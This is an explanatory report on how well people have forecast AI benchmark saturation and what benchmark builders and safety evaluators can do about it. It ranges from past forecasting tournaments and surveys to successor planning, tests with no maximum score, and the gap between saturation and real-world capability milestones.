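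He had also listed the improvements he expected on MATH and estimated what each would add. His estimates added up to about 14 points, but the actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data, and he hadn't foreseen the benefit of training a model on step-by-step solutions. This is a promising way to forecast because other people can check each part of the estimate. However, the evidence for it is thin, since he was grading his own forecasts on two questions.

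### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. For four AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

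| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Steinhardt had noticed the difference in 2023. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva nearly reached that level while the tournament was running. Steinhardt suspected that some experts had heard about Minerva before their first forecasts were due.

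Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For MATH, though, assuming no change would have produced a terrible forecast. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual's.

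### Dates for SWE-bench Verified

Most of these forecasters predicted a score on a fixed date. People on Metaculus also predicted when models would reach a fixed score, which is what a saturation forecast requires. Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) had nine forecasters by February 2025, and its *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) had 15 by September 2025.

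Judging these forecasts requires knowing when models passed each threshold. The highest score reported by companies was still 74.9% in about August 2025, then rose to 80.9% in November and 93.9% in April 2026. A third forecast came from a forum commenter, who fitted a polynomial to earlier SWE-bench scores and warned that the method was very naive.

| Threshold | Forecaster | Forecast date | When models passed it |
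|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Metaculus, 9 people | 29 July 2025 | August to November 2025 |
| 80% | Forum commenter | By November 2025 | By November 2025 |
| 90% | Metaculus, 15 people | 7 January 2026 | April 2026 |

Both Metaculus forecasts were too early, by up to four months for 75% and about three months for 90%. The middle half of the combined forecast for 75% ran from February 2025 to September 2026, which included the right date, but a 19-month range is of limited use for planning. There were so few forecasters that one or two more could have moved either median considerably.

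The commenter's date looks very accurate, though many people post such extrapolations and some will be right by luck. The commenter was replying to someone who was close to losing a bet on faster progress. The date is also correct only if we accept scores reported by companies. No entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard had scored above 80% by September 2026, so by that standard the forecasts for 80% and 90% were both far too early.

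### The AI Digest surveys

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about where AI would be at the end of the year. Some also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
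|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, very close to the expected share. But fewer than 40% of the people who answered these questions gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. After publishing, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, and it may not have recalculated the last figure in the OSWorld row.

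The accuracy of the median FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it came from two errors that partly cancelled. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10 points too high.

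People thus underestimated progress before the jump and somewhat overestimated it afterwards. The analysis's author also overestimated it, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December. Part of the overestimate arose because the 24% was measured by OpenAI and the final result by Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was only 18.7%.

o3 had already raised the record on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. The median forecaster expected it to rise another 16 points from there in the year, but it rose nine. Some respondents argued that companies were training hard for this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Both arguments were sensible. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of the miss, though some individuals may need to.

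Some respondents erred on Cybench because they relied on an impression that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores, which could attract scrutiny. Forecasting published scores therefore depends partly on predicting what companies will choose to publish.

These respondents weren't typical of AI researchers or of the public. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who held that view predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were no more accurate.

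A survey for 2026 followed, announced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its questions don't close until 31 December, but matching markets on the prediction site Manifold show how forecasts have changed. In February, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 13% chance that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier would reach 80% by the end of the year, and their median forecast was about 64%. By June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* put the chance of reaching 80% at about 99%. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, which is still open, had a median forecast of just under four months.

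Forecasters who do well one year can be wrong the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, Cotra forecast how long a software task models would be able to complete by December. Within about two months, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts seemed much too conservative. The longest measured time horizon in January was about five hours, and doubling at the 2019 to 2025 pace would have raised it to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours.

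### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports early results from 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more, which the researchers defined as saturation.

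*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was 94% by September 2026, so around three-quarters of the experts had predicted saturation more than three years too late. This is the most direct test so far of whether experts can predict when a benchmark will saturate.

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, proved wrong even sooner. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

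This miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test was tiny and its scores were very noisy. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The standard error on such a score is about 12 percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The record reached the experts' forecast for 2030 because one model solved four more problems than any of them.

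The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's time horizon forecasts, which came from a survey in April and May 2026. The forecasts were for METR's stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

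Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and 31 December would mean doubling about every seven months, roughly the average pace since 2019. A doubling time of 4.5 months, in the middle of the range Ho and colleagues estimated for recent progress, would have given a forecast of about 5.5 hours. The panel seems to have extended the older, slower trend, or at least expected progress to slow towards it.

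The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2028 from the superforecasters, 2030 from the experts and 2033 from the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level. These forecasts were for a win rather than a statistical tie, so they could still prove accurate. The institute's own trend line had put the tie in November, about four months too late.

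Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on both ForecastBench and METR's time horizon, whereas experts had expected faster progress in the 2022 tournament. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, and that experts predicted slightly more progress where they differed. The evidence doesn't support always preferring one group's forecasts.

### Todd's review

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. He included forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. Some were formal answers to the panel's questions, and others came from articles, interviews or scenarios. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were somewhat too optimistic.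 His rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months.

Three of his comparisons concern benchmarks. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. For LiveCodeBench Pro he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models also passed that a year early. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine hours. In October that forecast still seemed to be on track.

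Most of Todd's broader comparisons also show forecasters underestimating progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had given this only a 7% chance by December 2027. These comparisons don't show how well people predict benchmark scores, because success in research mathematics or in selling software depends on much more than a benchmark measures.

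Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This is roughly right for a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, since the logit rises by 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.2. Anyone who expects low scores to keep growing by the same number of points will therefore predict saturation much too late.

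The review is a useful but unsystematic collection of cases. It mixes different kinds of forecasts, and Todd counts some as on track before their deadlines had passed. His claim that almost everyone expected too little progress doesn't fit SWE-bench Verified well, because the Metaculus forecasters, the AI Digest respondents and Apollo Research all predicted slightly higher scores than models achieved.

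### Is underestimation the rule?

The Hypermind forecasts for 2022 and the AI Digest forecasts for 2025 include nine crowd medians made about a year ahead, all scored at the deadline. Seven were too low and two were too high. Of the seven, three were only slightly too low and four were too low by more than ten points. The larger overestimate was about seven points. If high and low errors were equally likely, at least seven of nine forecasts would be too low about 9% of the time. This is at most weak evidence that forecasts tend to be too low, particularly because a single advance can affect several benchmarks at once.

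The difference in size is easier to explain, because a frontier score is a record, which can jump but can't fall. If progress is slower than expected, the score at worst stays where it was, which limits how far a one-year forecast can overshoot. But a model like Minerva can add 40 points in a day. A forecaster might therefore choose a sensible median and still miss by more when the forecast is too low than when it is too high.

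Reviewing long-range forecasts before their deadlines makes underestimation look more common than it is. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026, as happened with FrontierMath, but nobody can show that it is too high until 2030. AI Digest's 2025 survey avoided this problem because every question had reached its deadline, and its results were more mixed than those in Todd's review. Waiting until 2030 would not have changed the FrontierMath result, though, because the experts' forecasts were already too low.

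People may also be more likely to write about surprising failures than about forecasts that went roughly as expected. Impressions of failure can also be wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes deciding that a prediction about AI and top mathematics journals had clearly failed, then looking more closely and finding the case more ambiguous. Overestimates do get some attention. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assess AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. They put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. At 65%, eight months of predicted progress would take about a year.

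Forecasters have overestimated progress in some other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Expectations for AI have sometimes been high. METR (2025) found that many experts and superforecasters already expected RE-Bench to be saturated by 2027.

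Short-range forecasts have missed by less time than long-range ones. The Metaculus forecasters missed by a few months, while the 2021 forecast for 50% on MATH and most experts' forecasts for 90% on FrontierMath missed by about three years or more. But the short-range errors were still large relative to the length of the wait. In September 2025, the Metaculus crowd expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in about four months, and they took about seven. Scores can also jump within a year. Hypermind's worst error came on a forecast less than 11 months ahead, and experts' 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was already wrong before 2026 began.

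Some groups' ranges have been more reliable than the missed medians might suggest. The AI Digest respondents' ranges were about the right width on average, and both of Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 gave reasonable probability to the actual results. But Hypermind's 90% ranges missed half the results in 2022. Three of the five results Todd scored fell within his ranges, though some of the five weren't about benchmarks. Steinhardt thinks most new forecasters make their ranges too narrow and improve with practice.

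### Are capabilities easier to predict than politics?

Despite these errors, some observers think capabilities have been one of the easier parts of AI to forecast. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people did well by taking smooth trends in AI performance seriously even when the implications sounded far-fetched. No comparable trend will show how voters will react to AI or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

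Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted that chatbots would reason by writing notes to themselves and later become agents, and it estimated the size of the largest training run in 2024 fairly well. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, which didn't happen as described. AI 2027, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, was also more accurate about technology than politics. It predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete independently.

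These examples show that a person can foresee the general direction of a technology years ahead, which is easier than naming the month a score will pass 90%. Most of them also come from one forecaster, whom people remember because the technical predictions did well.

The AI Digest survey gives a fairer comparison, because the same people answered all the questions with the same deadline. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the revenue result, and 73% contained the result on public concern, compared with 81% for the benchmarks. This supports Nardo's view but does not settle it, because the comparison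 uses only two non-benchmark questions and five benchmark questions.

Some economic forecasts have been easy, however. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they only had to predict that little would change. Benchmark forecasters know that scores will rise and have to estimate how fast.

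## Is tracking progress more useful than predicting a date?

Adamczewski cared less about when models would saturate MirrorCode than about describing what they can do. Neither he nor Burnham set this out as a formal argument, but their remarks on Epoch AI's podcast suggest one with four steps:

1. A benchmark's purpose is to describe what AI can do now.
2. That description keeps its value whenever saturation comes.
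3. Forecasts of saturation dates are unreliable.
4. Benchmark builders should therefore put their effort into measuring, not forecasting.

The conclusion depends mostly on the claim that the description remains useful. If it does, a saturation date would matter little even if forecasts were accurate. Otherwise, people need some estimate of the date, however poor, because without one they will plan around a guess that nobody has stated or checked.

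The claim is true of a benchmark's results but not of the benchmark itself. In ten years, people will still be able to learn something about the AI of spring 2026 from the fact that it could rebuild a 16,000-line program. But once models can rebuild every program in MirrorCode, the benchmark can't show whether the next model is better. A simple formula separates the two kinds of value:

V = R + mT

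A benchmark's first results have value *R*. The benchmark can then separate the best models for *T* more months, each of which adds value *m*. The argument for tracking works when *R* is large compared with *mT*, the total value of those later months.

Even if tracking progress is more useful than predicting a date, that is little reason to avoid forecasting altogether. A benchmark can take six months to build, while a rough forecast takes an afternoon, so forecasting takes little effort away from building benchmarks.

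### What a benchmark is worth without a date

A benchmark that is already saturated at release has a *T* of zero, but Burnham still thinks it can be valuable. Suppose a team spends four months building a test of company accounting, and the best model scores 98% on the first day. People now know which accounting tasks models can do. The team can run older models on the test to see when the ability appeared, and run cheaper ones later to see when they catch up. But the team can't tell how much harder the accounts would have to be before the best model failed.

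Burnham also recommends testing models on things they obviously can't do, perhaps every four months. A team that has already recorded failures and settled its methods can recognise the next jump in ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives the example of EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a long, campaign-style board game. Models play fairly well from the start but have improved little, if at all, with practice. If a later model did improve with practice, Epoch AI would have good evidence that the ability was new. However, scores near the floor show little of any gradual progress before the jump.

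Including tasks of very different sizes in a benchmark can help show roughly where models start to fail. If every program were the same size, scores might go from almost nothing to almost perfect within a couple of model releases, and show only that models could now handle that size. Adamczewski's design for MirrorCode could cover programs from about ten lines to the tens of millions in the Linux kernel, though the benchmark doesn't yet include any near the kernel's size.

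A small trial version of a benchmark can stop a team from spending months on a test that models can already pass. Burnham suggests releasing a few of the harder tasks first as a "trial balloon", and giving up on the project if models solve them. Even before that, a builder can try by hand to get a coding agent to do one task. If half a day's effort can't get an AI to do something useful, Burnham thinks it can be made into a benchmark.

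Epoch AI staff tried something similar at a team retreat. They laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked at which step each part was first used. The top models scored around 40%.

Such a trial shows whether models can do the tasks today, but not whether they will be able to when the full benchmark is ready, which was the podcast host's worry about projects that take six months. The builder has to forecast that, if only by considering how close the models came to doing the tasks.

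### Will an expensive test last long enough?

Whether an expensive benchmark is worth building can depend on how long it is expected to last. Suppose a funder values the first results at $1 million and each further month of useful measurement at $100,000. A benchmark that costs $2 million is worth paying for only if it lasts at least ten months. Demanding benchmarks have typically lasted between a few months and two years, so the funder has to estimate whether this one will last long enough. If it cost $200,000, the first results alone would justify it.

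Adamczewski responds to worries about cost by arguing that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so the benefits may keep pace with the costs. Burnham suggests thinking of the benchmarking budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. These are good reasons to spend more on benchmarks overall, but they don't help a funder choose between a test that will probably last three months and one that will probably last 18.

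Adamczewski also hopes to build benchmarks faster. He thinks MirrorCode would have gone much faster with three engineers, and AI already speeds up his technical work. But some of the work is hard to share or automate. Burnham personally reviews every entry in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, and says the main bottleneck is coming up with suitable problems. If engineering takes half of a six-month project and AI doubles the speed of that half, the project still takes four and a half months.

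AI may not yet help much with ideas for new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models can still help a person who is willing to sort through their suggestions, as Adamczewski did when looking for programs to include in MirrorCode.

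### Tests that can rule out dangerous abilities

Benchmark saturation matters most when someone needs to show that a model *cannot* do something. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some AI developers have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. One such capability is helping people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

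A low score on a hard enough test for a dangerous ability is evidence that a model lacks that ability. Once the model scores high, the developer can no longer use the test as evidence of safety, though a high score doesn't prove that the model has the ability, since the real task may be harder than the test.

Tests hard enough to track progress are running out. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. In March, Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR might struggle to create tasks to measure models' true time horizons through the end of the year.

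Anthropic had a similar problem when it assessed Opus 4.6. The model did so well on the company's tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it could replace an entry-level researcher. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said that the model couldn't. Their opinion is relevant, but outsiders can't rerun the survey as they could a test, and the researchers were judging their own employer's model.

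METR's November update to its suite added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America. But the update came nine months after Opus 4.6 had solved most of the existing long tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR is tracking are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are slow to prepare. Having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work before a model attempted any of them.

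Even a low score may not be reassuring for long. Epoch AI points out that testing a model before release can't establish the upper limit of its abilities if it can improve through practice afterwards. A task that takes an impractical number of tokens today may also become affordable as prices fall.

Many safety policies are *if-then commitments*, in which a company promises to take a certain precaution if its models reach a certain capability. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy notes that people with different beliefs about the pace of AI progress can agree to these, because the precautions depend on capability thresholds. But it warns that the commitments rely on accurate evaluations, which are "not on track" for the role people expect of them. The argument for tracking progress over predicting a date is weakest here, because a replacement test has to be ready before the old one fails, so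 someone has to estimate when that will be.

### Measuring a change after it has happened

Laws and company policies take time to change, and measurement can't give advance warning by itself. A regulator might need a year to replace a test named in its rules. If it starts when it notices scores climbing and the test saturates ten months later, the rules will depend on an uninformative test for two months. Companies can usually act faster, but they still need time to build new safeguards.

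Outsiders may also get the measurements late. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that the decline sped up about sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. It dates the change to February, nine months before OpenAI published the data. Some delay is unavoidable even inside a company, because it takes several new models to distinguish a faster trend from one unusually good result.

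Sometimes outsiders never see the evidence. Anthropic let METR examine internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Publishing these figures regularly would let people learn of changes sooner, though still only after they had happened.

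Tracking shows changes late, but forecasters often missed the same changes, so the delay doesn't prove that forecasting works better. The strongest argument for a forecast is that it can persuade people to prepare for a jump, though the jump may not come.

People who care only about tracking also need to plan for saturation, because changing the test can change the trend. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, the first figure implies tenfold growth and the second seventeenfold. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Evaluators can detect such a shift by running both suites on the same models, but only while both suites can still distinguish between those models. The new suite therefore has to be ready before the old one saturates.

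### Planning from a range of dates

A benchmark builder can use a range of dates to plan a successor. Suppose the successor takes six months to make, and the builder gives the current test a 10% chance of saturating within six months, 25% within nine, 50% within a year and 75% within 18 months.

Starting too late risks a gap with no working test. Starting too early also has a cost, because the successor ages while the old test still works, and its tasks may be too easy by the time anyone needs it. If *g* is the cost of a month's gap and *e* the cost of a month's overlap, the successor should be ready when the chance that the old test has already saturated reaches:

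p = e / (e + g)

Before that point, waiting another month saves more in expected overlap than it adds in expected gap. After it, the reverse is true. The best starting date therefore depends on how much worse a gap is than an overlap:

| A month's gap is | Acceptable chance of a gap | Successor ready | Start work |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a month's overlap | 50% | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| 3 times as bad | 25% | Month 9 | Month 3 |
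| 9 times as bad | 10% | Month 6 | Now |
| 19 times as bad | 5% | Before month 6 | Already too late |

A company that uses the test to rule out a dangerous ability might well be in the last row. It should always be preparing a successor to the test.

None of these decisions depends on how late a benchmark might saturate. The builder would start on the same day whether the test had a 90% chance of saturating within two years or within four. An author who can't say when a benchmark will probably saturate may still be able to say how soon it plausibly could, which is more useful for planning.

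The early end of a forecast can also be wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Cotra's best guess was over 100 hours. If the builder is similarly mistaken and the real chance of saturation within nine months is 40%, starting in month 3 carries a much higher risk than the table shows.

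### Starting when scores reach a set level

A builder can plan to start on a successor when the best score reaches a certain level, rather than on a chosen date. On the invented benchmark used earlier to illustrate S-curves, the score passes 80% about six months before it reaches 90%. If the trend held, a builder who started at 80% would finish just in time.

On SWE-bench Verified, that builder would have been about a month late. The best score reported by a company passed 80% in November 2025 and 90% in April 2026. Starting at 70% would have given the builder more than a year before scores passed 90%, because OpenAI's o3 passed 70% around the start of 2025.

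Scores can jump without warning. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a test of how well models keep track of large amounts of data, when no earlier score had reached 40%. A builder waiting for a score of 50% before starting work would have started with the score already at 80%. The trigger has to be low enough to allow for such jumps, so choosing it means guessing how large they might be. The builder therefore still has to make a forecast, but it covers a shorter period and can be revised as scores come in.

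AI companies could use triggers to slow themselves down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, even if that took longer than expected. A benchmark builder doesn't have the option of waiting, because models keep improving whether or not a successor benchmark is ready.

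Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports working on shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

### Tests with no maximum score

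Another approach is to build a benchmark that has no maximum score. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had models write programs that competed in six games, including poker and a tank battle. In each round, two competing models each had up to 30 steps to edit their programs, which then played each other. The models could see records of the games but not their opponent's code. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each.

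The results are Elo ratings, in which a lead of *d* points gives this expected chance of winning a tournament:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 1,389 points and GPT-5 second with 1,360. Those ratings give Sonnet about a 54% chance of beating GPT-5 and about a 93% chance of beating Qwen3 Coder, which came last with 952. A better model would simply get a higher rating. However, Yang told Snorkel AI that fewer people have taken up CodeClash than ProgramBench.

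But a rating only compares models with one another. It doesn't describe what they can do, which is the main thing Adamczewski wants from a benchmark. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by having models play a series of programs written by people, 58 for one game and 264 for another. No model beat them all. This makes the results clearer but brings back a maximum score, since a model could eventually beat every human program.

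People may not remain useful opponents for AI models for long. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the 2025 AtCoder finals' division for open-ended problems. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the other division, which requires exact solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that a year later, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in that division and beat every human finalist.

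Contests between models can also saturate. If a game has a best strategy and several models find it, chance will decide who wins. Tracking progress this way also takes a lot of computing time. Adding a ninth model on the same schedule would require 480 more tournaments against the original eight, or about 600 hours at the average of 75 minutes each. The comparison works only while the older models remain available.

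Epoch AI recommends optimisation problems, where a model can keep improving on the best human result. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much models can speed up numerical programs. These tests could stay useful long after models overtake people, but they too will stop distinguishing between the best models if the remaining improvements become very small.

### Who should make the forecast?

People who plan around a benchmark need a forecast, but someone other than its author can make it. Authors know the tasks best and often see early results first, but outside forecasters have less reason to want the benchmark to look durable, and some have more practice with probabilities. Combining several people's forecasts usually helps too.

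Benchmark authors could help by publishing what forecasters need, such as task sizes, the budget for each attempt, known faults and older models' scores, and by stating what would count as saturation. Adamczewski could then concentrate on measurement without leaving funders and regulators to guess. Since the full MirrorCode paper came out in June, outsiders have had a set of programs, a scoring rule and a first round of results to work from.

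## How does saturating a benchmark differ from reaching a capability milestone?

We can determine when MirrorCode has saturated from its programs and scoring rule, but they aren't enough to determine when AI can do a software engineer's job. Being able to do that job is a *capability milestone*, a real-world ability that people define independently of any one test. Many people who ask when a benchmark will saturate actually want to know when AI will reach a milestone, and the two dates can be years apart.

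### Two kinds of date

| | Saturation of a benchmark | Capability milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Example | When will a model first score 90% on MirrorCode? | When will AI be able to do a software engineer's job? |
| What settles it | A score under stated rules | Results in real work, measured against a definition |
| What can move the date if models stay the same | Faulty tasks, leaked answers, a new scaffold, a larger budget | A different definition, a stricter judge |
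| Who judges | The benchmark's authors or an independent evaluator | Employers, customers and researchers, who may disagree |

The definition of a milestone can matter as much as the evidence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and says Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. Someone whose definition included those jobs could accept all of Mollick's observations and still give a much later date.

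Adamczewski doesn't find the term AGI very useful. AI is far better at some things than others, so it could have huge effects on society before it can do everything a person can. He would rather pick out the abilities that matter most and build benchmarks for those.

### Either event can come first

A benchmark can saturate early because it covers only a narrow part of an ability. Winograd schemas are short puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham recalled a list of five conditions that would show AGI had arrived, one of which was a high enough score on these puzzles. Models have since more or less mastered them, without sudden, large changes in the world.

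Models scored very differently on two tests of paid computer work when the podcast came out in May 2026. Burnham described OpenAI's GDPval as close to saturated. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects from the freelancing site Upwork, models mostly weren't close to satisfying a customer. GDPval gives a model the documents it needs and usually asks for one document back, while most of the freelance projects require images or other media. A forecast of when AI could do freelance computer work would have been too early if it were based on GDPval alone.

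Contamination can also make a benchmark saturate early, since a model that remembers an answer doesn't need the ability to work it out.

A model can also have an ability before the benchmark saturates. Faulty tasks or a small budget can keep its score down. A small budget may be why Claude Opus 4.6 failed to rebuild Pkl in MirrorCode. Burnham observes that coding agents are useful on many tasks unlike those in public benchmarks. He suspects that AI companies train on a far wider range of tasks than outsiders see.

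A capability milestone can therefore come before or after a benchmark saturates. Estimating the gap requires checking how well high-scoring models do the work itself. METR and Epoch AI have both tried this.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A model solves a SWE-bench Verified task if its fix passes the hidden tests. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the fix and merge it into the software. In March 2026, METR compared these two standards by having four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 fixes that AI models had written for 95 tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

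The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a fix. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them the fixes had passed automated tests and asked them not to object if a model had written no tests of its own. This made the review somewhat easier to pass.

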